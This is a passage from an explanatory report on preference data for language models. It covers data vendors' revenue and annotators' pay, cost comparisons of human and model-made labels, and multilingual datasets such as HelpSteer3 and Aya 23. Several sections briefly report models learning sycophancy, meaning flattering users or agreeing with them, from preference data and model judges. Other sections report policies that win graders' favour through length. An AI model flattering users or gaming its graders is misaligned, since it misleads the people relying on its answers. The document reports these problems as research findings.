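Spending on human data has continued to rise, though the clearest recent figures are for one company, Mercor. Founded in 2023 as a recruitment service, it finds professionals to produce training data and test models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of large models, and roughly two thirds went to the contractors who did the work. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, slightly more than Scale and Surge together reportedly took in during 2024.

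In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor also plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and seek clients among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Competition between developers has also changed which vendors they buy from. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI stopped using Scale because of its new ties to a competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Surge, which charged two to five times Scale's rates, was in a good position to take over the work.

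Much of the new money pays for tests of a model's answers rather than for choices between two answers. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* calls such preferences "a crude signal", because a model may learn to tell users they have made an excellent point when it should be checking facts. A computer can test code by running it, but for a financial analysis or an advertisement, developers now pay professionals to write the test. An expert sets a realistic task, writes an ideal answer and lists the criteria a good answer must meet. Graders, often other models, can then score new answers against the list, and reinforcement learning can use the scores as rewards.

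Such an exercise should lose value more slowly than a comparison of two particular answers, because its criteria can be applied to whatever the next model writes, until models meet all of them every time. Vendors also build practice environments, simulated workplaces where a model carries out a task with software. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

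Vendors ask far more for records of user actions and work tasks than for comparisons. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on China's data vendors, reports asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a full recording of a work task. Chinese buyers have become more careful as a result, and now calculate the return on each purchase, train models with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorderly. Exercises with definite answers can be faulty too. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

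### Annotators' pay and conditions

The move to expert work has raised hourly rates for some people without making their income secure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had lost content marketing work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, which led her to Mercor. An AI system interviewed her, and the job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

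Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Each task took hours, and managers called the developer only "the client". She liked the work and the pay. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. Katya accepted and worked until she had to sleep. This time she graded chatbot conversations on whether the model had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. If so, Katya, a writer recruited for copywriting, was deciding which tone suited learners in those countries.

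Pay varies widely. *Surge Ai* (2025), a running digest of press coverage, says a March 2026 investigation of Mercor and similar work found pay of about $16 to $45 an hour. *Feeding the machine* puts Surge's pay at around $30. Workers in California have sued Surge and Scale, alleging unpaid wages and misclassification as independent contractors, who lack protections such as overtime pay.

Foody calls the industry "a new category of work" and says Mercor's network has more than five million experts. About 30,000 people, less than 1% of that network, work on its platform in a typical week, according to a company figure reported by 凤凰网. Their work depends on a few large clients. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed them by late July.

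These rates are for professionals working in English and are a poor guide to pay elsewhere. Meta's account of Llama 2 describes the annotators' entrance tests in detail, but not their pay or the countries where they lived.

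## Human or model-made labels: what a fixed budget buys

A model can write two answers to a prompt and choose between them for one or two cents. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human comparisons and on synthetic ones, in which a model judges the answers and often writes the prompts too, and trained the same models on each. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data improved the models more than $1,000 of human data did. At $13,000, human data overtook synthetic data on one of the two tasks, for two of the three models.

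### How a model labels a pair

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an Anthropic assistant to avoid harm without any human judgements of harmfulness. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts, and the team trained it to imitate the rewrites. The assistant then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A second model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one of 16 written principles picked at random. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

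The label came from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the letters A and B. If it gave A 0.30 and B 0.10, for example, the label would be 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that limits the target difference between the two responses' reward scores to ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

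People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from these and the model-made harm labels. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. But the test was tilted in its favour, because the older human labels had often rewarded evasive refusals, while the crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

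This approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), soon spread beyond safety. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from one to five for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. Four answers make six pairs, and the dataset yielded 340,025 comparisons. The pool included large and small models from the same family so that a family's writing style would not become a sign of quality.

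To check GPT-4's judgement, three students compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55–58%). Random choices would agree 33% of the time.

The order of the answers also affects which one a model judge chooses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 models each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Averaging the two judgements removes much of this bias but doubles the cost.

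### The experiment

Banerjee and colleagues trained the base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each run began with SFT on the chosen answers and continued with DPO on the pairs, using small add-on matrices.

The human comparisons came from existing datasets, which the team priced at $1.30 per pair. The main source for conversation was Nvidia's HelpSteer3, and for summaries it was data collected by Stiennon and colleagues.

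For the synthetic data, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters simulated a user with a randomly assigned persona and wrote two candidate answers. Filters removed roughly half of the conversations and posts. Qwen3 32B compared each remaining pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote set the label. Each pair cost $0.0102 for conversation and $0.0194 for summaries.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
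|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Writing the synthetic conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67. A typical vote matched the majority 91.9% of the time, so a single vote per pair would have produced the same label for about 92% of pairs, at a total cost of about $48. At that rate, the price of one human pair would buy 2,800 synthetic pairs, compared with 127 in the experiment.

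### What each budget bought

The team measured win rates on 2,048 test prompts per task, using the model gpt-oss-20b to compare each new answer with the chosen answer in the human test data.

On conversation, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest checking that share during training, as an easy way to spot a decline before a full evaluation.

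The human-labelled HelpSteer3 data had little effect at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it raised Llama and Qwen above their best results with synthetic data, but not Olmo. The models were still improving with more human data when the experiment stopped, so it is unknown how much further they could have improved.

Human data did not catch up with synthetic data on summaries. Llama reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise before training, and small amounts of human data made its summaries worse.

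| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A few hundred examples may disrupt an ability the model already has without being enough to replace it. A team that can afford only a small human dataset could therefore get better results without it, at least with this training recipe.

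Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data did not help either. Spending 95% of the money on human data buys 9,500 human pairs and leaves enough for about 63,700 synthetic ones, so most of the data is still synthetic. Even at 99%, synthetic pairs outnumber human pairs by about 1.3 to one. The mixtures' average scores were nearly always lower than that of the better source alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures scored 52–56%, lower than either source alone.

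Results also differed among the human datasets. SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models worse at conversation than before training. A comment's score also reflects its humour and visibility, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in score did not fix the problem. According to the paper's main text, results with Anthropic's data fell between those with SHP and HelpSteer3, although an appendix describes Anthropic's data as used only for evaluation.

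### Is the comparison fair?

The price for human labels is a rough estimate based on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and the labour cost at least $60,000 in total. Banerjee and colleagues divided that sum by the number of conversations, about 45,000 in the published dataset, which gives about $1.30 each. But the crowdworkers chose between two answers at every turn, and most conversations had one to four turns, so a single comparison may have cost well under $1.30. However, Ganguli and colleagues say that engineers' time and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold, which would be $13 or more per conversation.

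Banerjee and colleagues tried prices for human labels from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions held. A wider range would not make human data the better choice at low budgets. 10,000 pairs would cost $6,700 at the $0.67 per comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated from a Google annotation service, and $60,000 to $180,000 at the $6 to $18 that Lambert's estimates imply for Llama 2.

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of data contain different answers. The human-labelled summary pairs compare texts from models of about 2020, while the synthetic pairs compare texts from a 2024 model. Because training began with SFT on the chosen answers, each model learned to imitate the writing in its own dataset. The gap on summaries may therefore come mostly from better writing in the synthetic data rather than from the source of the labels.

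The synthetic conversations also suited the test better, because the team modelled their format and length on Anthropic's data, which supplied the test prompts. They averaged 180 tokens, the same as Anthropic's, while HelpSteer3's examples averaged 1,052. A company commissioning human comparisons for a particular product could tailor them in the same way.

One model chose the synthetic labels and another scored the results, so any bias the two share would favour synthetic data. Two of the paper's authors checked 50 answers per task and agreed with the scoring model 72% and 76% of the time on conversation, and 78% and 66% on summaries. That is close to their agreement with each other, but 100 examples cannot rule out a bias shared by the models. The scoring instructions for summaries also said to ignore whether a summary kept the poster's tone or read like human writing, which some readers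 would care about.

All the data is in English, and every trained model has 7 or 8 billion parameters. A stronger generator or judge could raise the best performance reached with synthetic data. The budgets exclude the cost of training, and the whole study used about 9,650 processor-hours.

### The same answers, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the labels themselves. They took existing human comparisons, had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs of answers, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train small PaLM 2 policies, and people judged the results.

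| Result according to human judges | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people liked the two policies equally on summaries and helpfulness. This is better evidence for model labels than Banerjee and colleagues' results, because the answers were the same and the judges were human. But the comparisons covered familiar tasks in English, where a general model could already roughly predict what people wanted.

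The labelling model did not have to be larger than the model it trained. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the data, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. For models, as for people, judging an answer seems to be easier than writing one.

The reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices for helpfulness 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on model labels. The resulting policies were still equally popular, so a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how popular its policy will be.

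Lee and colleagues found that having a model judge each pair of summaries more times made its labels match people's choices less often. When the model reasoned through each pair once, always choosing the most probable next token, it agreed with people 78.0% of the time. Averaging 16 randomly sampled attempts lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%. Qwen3 32B may behave differently, but the result raises doubts about whether 32 votes per pair were worth 99% of the synthetic budget.

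Prices have since fallen sharply. Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 rates, including a second judgement with the two responses in reverse order. The same number of tokens costs about $0.0006 at the rates Banerjee and colleagues used for Qwen3 32B.

### How open projects build their pairs

The answers in UltraFeedback came from a fixed pool of other people's models. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists expanding preference data with on-policy answers, meaning answers from the model being trained, among its main contributions.

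Using stronger models to write the answers can make a preference dataset less useful. The Olmo team tried this when it updated its previous model's preference data, and gained nothing. According to *Olmo 3*, the answers had probably all become so good that the chosen and rejected ones no longer differed enough. The team then built GPT-judged pairs with a deliberate gap in quality, and these worked much better than the old data. Adding the pairs described in the DPO section, which match a strong model's answer with a weak model's, helped further because the two kinds of pair improved different abilities.

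Both kinds of label also favoured longer answers. Before filtering, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs.

### An audit of five public datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five open preference datasets with identical settings. They report scores averaged over 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code.

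| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

TuluDPO, the Tülu 3 preference data, ranked first for both models. HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset with human ratings, added little. It is small, and the audit's model judge rated 35% of its prompts average or worse, so its weak result is not much evidence about human judgement in general.

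The audit also used a separate reward model to score both answers in every pair. In four of the datasets, the chosen answer scored higher only 70–80% of the time. The rate was higher for the code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easier to spot. Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as a sign of unreliable labels. Some labels must be unreliable, but InstructGPT's trained annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so many of the disagreements could be close calls.

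Removing doubtful pairs did help. The team selected pairs from all five datasets by prompt quality, type of task and reward score. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on important benchmarks. Filtering on prompt quality or reward score alone was not enough. But the selection depends on one reward model's scores, and most of the tests have a correct answer, so the gains don't show whether people would prefer the trained model's tone or advice.

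### Where human judgement still helps

Model judges can make mistakes that people catch. On reasoning questions in the UltraFeedback study, GPT-4 recorded more losses for the trained model than student judges did. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' verdicts.

A model trained on a model judge's choices also learns the judge's biases. In the tests described in the GPT-4o section, model judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass to a model even through neutral preference data. If so, removing the flattering examples would not be enough to prevent it.

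People may be most useful when they correct a model's labels selectively. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement usually meant the label was correct. Where the reward model strongly disagreed, the team reversed the label automatically, and people labelled the less certain pairs ranked next to these. The team trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the model labels most likely to be right. They ran this cycle up to five times.

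Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels for 7% of the Reddit summary data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without human labels, five more rounds on Anthropic's data raised it only from 75.0% to 75.7%, so the improvement depended on new information from people. The team then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' answers with the SFT model's.

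| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Correcting selected labels worked better than using a fully human dataset, probably because the method also left out noisy pairs. Mixing the two kinds of label may have failed for Banerjee and colleagues because they added human pairs without considering where the synthetic labels were weak.

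The accuracy figures look too high for ordinary annotation. Anthropic's annotators agreed on 63% of its helpfulness comparisons. At that rate, even a perfect model of their preferences could predict only about 76% of individual choices (0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63). The labels in this test were probably more consistent than Anthropic's, so a team working with raw judgements can expect a smaller gain.

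At $1.30 each, human labels for 10,000 pairs cost $13,000. Human labels for 6% of them cost $780, and making all the pairs synthetically adds about $100. The difficult pairs may take people longer to label and so cost more. The method also relies on the labelling model having a basic grasp of the task, which is less likely in a language that was rare in its training data.

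## HelpSteer3-Preference: hiring annotators in 13 languages

A team that doubts a model's judgement in some language has to hire people who speak it, as Nvidia did for 13 languages other than English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples, each with a prompt, two answers and the judgements of several annotators. About a fifth of the samples (8,063) are multilingual. The rest are in English, with 18,638 general samples, 4,918 on science and mathematics, and 8,857 on programming. The predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, had 9,125 samples, all with English prompts.

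### Recruiting and instructing the annotators

Nvidia hired annotators through Scale AI for the English parts and through Translated, a translation company, for the other languages. Together, the two vendors recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science, experience as software engineers for programming, and evidence of fluency for the multilingual part.

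The annotators' locations varied by type of task. For general English prompts, 85% were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The multilingual group was more dispersed, with the largest shares in China (12.9%), South Korea (7.1%) and Taiwan (6.0%). India and Egypt supplied more than a third of the programming annotators, who worked in English, but the dataset contains no Hindi or Arabic.

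Three to five people judged each sample independently. They rated both answers on qualities such as correctness and clarity, explained each helpfulness rating in two to ten sentences, and then chose the better answer on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. They could search the web but not use a language model. Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, but Wang and colleagues do not report the price per judgement.

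Annotation can go wrong even with detailed instructions. For a related dataset, Nvidia asked people to edit answers using other annotators' feedback, but many early edits ignored it. *HelpSteer 3*, the description published with the data, reports that Nvidia had not made this requirement clear to its vendor, which later redid some of the work. Such a mistake would be harder to notice in a language that nobody on the buyer's team can read.

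### How thin the coverage becomes

The sample counts below are calculated from the published shares.

| Language | Share of the multilingual part | Approximate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 2,435 |
| Korean | 10.4% | 839 |
| French | 10.1% | 814 |
| Spanish | 10.1% | 814 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 564 |
| German | 6.2% | 500 |
| Russian | 6.0% | 484 |
| Portuguese | 5.6% | 452 |
| Italian | 5.2% | 419 |
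| Vietnamese | 2.4% | 194 |
| Dutch | 2.4% | 194 |
| Polish | 2.2% | 177 |
| Indonesian | 2.1% | 169 |

Nvidia kept 5% of the data for validation, which leaves about 160 Indonesian samples for training, some of them ties. The Chinese samples mix Simplified and Traditional characters. All the programming prompts are in English.

A reward model can apply some of what it learns in one language to others, so it may not need thousands of comparisons in each. But 160 samples can hardly cover the range of things Indonesian speakers ask for, let alone how their preferences differ.

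### What fuller coverage would cost

Suppose a team wants 10,000 comparisons in each of the 13 languages, with three judgements per comparison. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 was the number of human pairs at which human data overtook synthetic data on English conversation for two of three models. The calculation is:

13 × 10,000 × 3 = 390,000 judgements

390,000 × $1.30 = $507,000

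That is $39,000 per language. The $1.30 price is the previous section's rough estimate for American crowdworkers, and real prices would vary with local wages and the supply of qualified people. With five judgements per comparison, the total would be $845,000. Nvidia discarded "a substantial proportion" of its initial data but didn't say how much. If the team had to discard a fifth, it would need to buy 12,500 comparisons per language, and the total for three judgements each would rise to about $634,000.

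These figures exclude management and quality control. Much of that work is the same for 169 comparisons as for 10,000, so the smallest collections cost the most per comparison.

Computing costs far less than annotation. Training Nvidia's multilingual reward model took 48 H100 hours, or about $144 at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier. Collecting the minimum of three judgements for each of its 8,063 samples would cost about $31,000 at $1.30 per judgement.

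### Prompts from early ChatGPT users

The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Nvidia sampled each language roughly in proportion to its share of that collection. Korean therefore has about five times as many samples as Indonesian, although South Korea has only about a fifth of Indonesia's population. Languages whose speakers rarely used ChatGPT in its first months, or rarely shared their conversations, received few samples or none.

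This choice gave Nvidia real requests instead of invented or translated ones, but it also limited the data to what people asked an early model. Wang and colleagues suspect that users sent simpler prompts in languages other than English because models were weaker then, especially in those languages. If so, when models perform poorly in a language, there are fewer and simpler prompts available for improving them.

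The answers were newer. Nvidia had 17 models write them, with two different models answering each prompt. It also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in longer conversations, so a user's follow-up question could refer to something that wasn't in the new answer. A check of about 100 conversations suggested that this was rare.

### Reasons written in English

Annotators had to explain every preference in 10 to 50 English words, whatever the language of the prompt. Nvidia's researchers could read the reasons for a choice between two Polish answers without knowing Polish. The rule also excluded anyone who could not write English. In many countries, people who can write English are likely to differ from the rest of the population in education, work and exposure to English-language media, so they may also prefer different answers.

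The multilingual reasons averaged 144 characters, compared with 228 for general English prompts. Writing in a second language may be one cause. A companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (2025), reports the same pattern in its longer written feedback and offers another explanation: the multilingual prompts were straightforward and needed little fact-checking.

The guidelines also included the line "It is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English." In one example, annotators were to deduct two points on a five-point scale when a model answered a Chinese prompt in English, but four when it answered in Japanese. For a Chinese speaker who reads neither language, both answers are useless. A reward model trained on such judgements may penalise English answers to non-English prompts too lightly.

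### What happens to disagreement

Nvidia recorded each choice as a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. It dropped a sample if any annotator considered neither answer valid. For the rest, it kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped the sample if these differed by more than two points. The final label was the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. Samples whose average rounded to zero remained in the published data, but Nvidia did not train its reward models on them.

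These invented examples show the effect:

| Annotators' judgements | Judgements kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, −2, −2 | +2, +2, +2 | The second answer wins unanimously |
| +2, +2, −2 | None | Nvidia drops the sample |
| +1, +1, −1 | All three | A tie, unused in reward-model training |

Under these rules, the three remaining annotators favour the same answer in every pair used to train a reward model. Two annotators who prefer different answers can be within two points of each other only if they chose −1 and +1. The average of any three scores that mix −1 and +1 rounds to zero, so the pair is left out.

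The team found that outlying judgements often came from people who had misunderstood the task or missed something important. Removing them makes sense when one answer contains an error, but the procedure can also remove judgements that reflect a difference in taste. If the first example concerned a Spanish answer, with three annotators in Mexico and two in Spain, removing the two judgements from Spain would turn a regional difference into a unanimous verdict. Nobody could recover that difference from the published data, because Nvidia released only the three judgements it kept. The Community Alignment case treats such differences as information.

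Other instructions also limited the influence of annotators' personal taste. Annotators had to put helpfulness and correctness first, and could consider length or complexity only to break a tie. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, subjects on which people in different countries might reasonably want different answers.

Agreement between annotators looks high partly because Wang and colleagues measured it after removing outliers and strong disagreements. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for programming and 0.857 for the multilingual part.

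The multilingual annotators' scores clustered nearer the middle of the scale, which lowers kappa even when the distance between annotators stays the same. Their lower kappa therefore does not necessarily mean that they disagreed more. Multiplying one minus kappa by the variance of the final scores gives a rough measure of the distance between annotators. This is 0.41 for the multilingual part (0.143 × 1.70²) and 0.43 for general prompts (0.104 × 2.04²).

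Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the milder scores. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements than Translated did, or the simpler prompts may have produced answers of similar quality. Either way, more ties mean fewer usable comparisons. Nvidia's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for DPO, handles a tie by using the first answer as both the chosen and the rejected one. The two terms in the DPO loss then cancel, so the pair uses computing time without changing the policy.

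### The reward models

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B on different parts of the data. They used a scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −m log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Llama 2's reward models instead used the grades to set a margin subtracted inside the formula.

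The team tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a reward model scores a correct answer above a flawed one. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the flawed answer is also longer or more heavily formatted.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| All parts | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
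| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

The multilingual model did best on RM-Bench despite having a quarter as much training data as the English one. It was less easily misled by length. When both answers were concise, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When only the flawed answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. This may be because chosen answers were 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual training data, compared with 8.7% for general English prompts and 19.4% for programming.

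The two groups differed in language, vendors and prompts, and any of these could explain the gap, so it does not show that speakers of other languages care less about length. The results also do not show that the multilingual model judges Korean or Polish well, since both tests are in English and the team reports no results for individual languages. The M-RewardBench case covers tests in other languages.

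Combining all the data gave worse results on both tests than using either the English or the multilingual part alone. Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, handled the combined data better. One trained on all of it scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. But both training it and using it to make each judgement took more than 100 times as much computing as with the ordinary reward model. Nvidia has continued with this approach. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* page on Hugging Face lists 16 models that cite the paper, including a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model from Nvidia.

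### From reward models to policies

The team then used the ordinary reward models for RLHF, again starting from Llama 3.3 70B. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), sampling four answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Like GRPO, RLOO needs no value model. Wang and colleagues chose it because it had clearly outperformed PPO and DPO in their earlier work on HelpSteer2-Preference.

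| Policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Average length on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 characters |
| Trained with the English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 characters |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 characters |

Both policies improved, and the English reward model produced the larger gains. It also made answers more than three times as long. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the English policy added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. The other policy wrote a tune and a short explanation. The models that grade these tests tend to give wordy answers higher scores, so some of the English policy's lead may come from length alone. The English run also used more prompts and five times as much computing.

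The multilingual comparisons improved a model without making it more verbose. Wang and colleagues do not report how either policy performed in any of the 13 languages, so the experiment does not show how the annotators' judgements affected responses for people who speak those languages.

### Volunteers and other ways to collect

Before HelpSteer3, the main open multilingual preference dataset was *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023). More than 13,500 unpaid volunteers built it by writing, rating and ranking messages in 35 languages, producing 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings.

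The project had less control over what it received. English and Spanish dominated, and the organisers attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community. English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian made up over 83% of messages, leaving fewer than 1,000 on average for each of the other 30 languages. Volunteers also preferred some tasks to others. So many wrote opening prompts that the project chose which to continue by lottery, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past the first message.

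A few contributors produced much of the data. Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26, but these figures appear to come from a survey with only 270 responses. Using volunteers avoids paying wages, but it favours people with spare time and an interest in AI.

The volunteers ranked replies that other people had written. When the team used these rankings for RLHF on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model, some scores rose and others fell. Köpf and colleagues suspect that rankings of the model's own answers would have worked better, as they had for InstructGPT.

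Chatbot Arena has the advantage that its volunteers judge models' answers, and they write in 96 languages. But the vast majority of the data is in English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Letting people use any language does little to balance the data if most of them write in English.

Newer projects try to get more from each hour of human work. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes experts who tested prompts and accepted or rejected the models' answers. Pairing accepted answers with rejected ones produced preference data without a separate round of annotation. A language model then translated the samples to create matching Arabic and English versions. This project also kept only examples on which the experts reached satisfactory agreement. *CroCo* (2026) avoids collecting preferences in each language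 by training multilingual models on their own answers, guided by an existing reward model. This saves the cost of hiring speakers, but whoever supplied the reward model's training data decides what counts as a good answer.

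## Aya 23: preference training in 23 languages with translated prompts

Developers would not need annotators in every language if preference training in a few languages also improved a model's responses in the others. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested this on Aya 23 8B, Cohere's open model with 8 billion parameters. The model covers 23 languages, spoken by about half the world's population. It had gone through pretraining and SFT but not preference training, so the team could measure what preference training added.

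An earlier project, Okapi (2023), ran RLHF separately in 26 languages on data that relied heavily on translation. Multilingual models with no preference training, including Aya 23, later outperformed its models. Dang and colleagues wanted to know whether the method or the data caused Okapi's poor results.

### Translated answers as bad examples

The team took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and used the NLLB translation model to translate them into the other 22 languages. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which is proficient mainly in English, answered the English version, and the team machine-translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer.

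Translated text often keeps traces of the original language, which researchers call translationese. Spanish speakers, for example, usually leave out the word for "I" because the verb ending shows who is speaking, but a translation from English may keep it in sentence after sentence. A model that learns from translated answers can pick up such habits. Preference training on a translated English dataset does nothing to discourage them, because the chosen and rejected answers both contain translationese.

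In Dang and colleagues' pairs, usually only one answer was a translation, and the reward model rejected it 91% of the time. DPO therefore moves the policy away from whatever distinguishes the translated answers. That includes translationese, but also Command's weaker performance in other languages and any other difference between the two models. To separate these effects, the team would have had to compare Command R+'s direct answers with translations of its own English answers.

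Other developers can't simply copy the recipe. Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' output, and the team needed a special exception.

### Four datasets and two training methods

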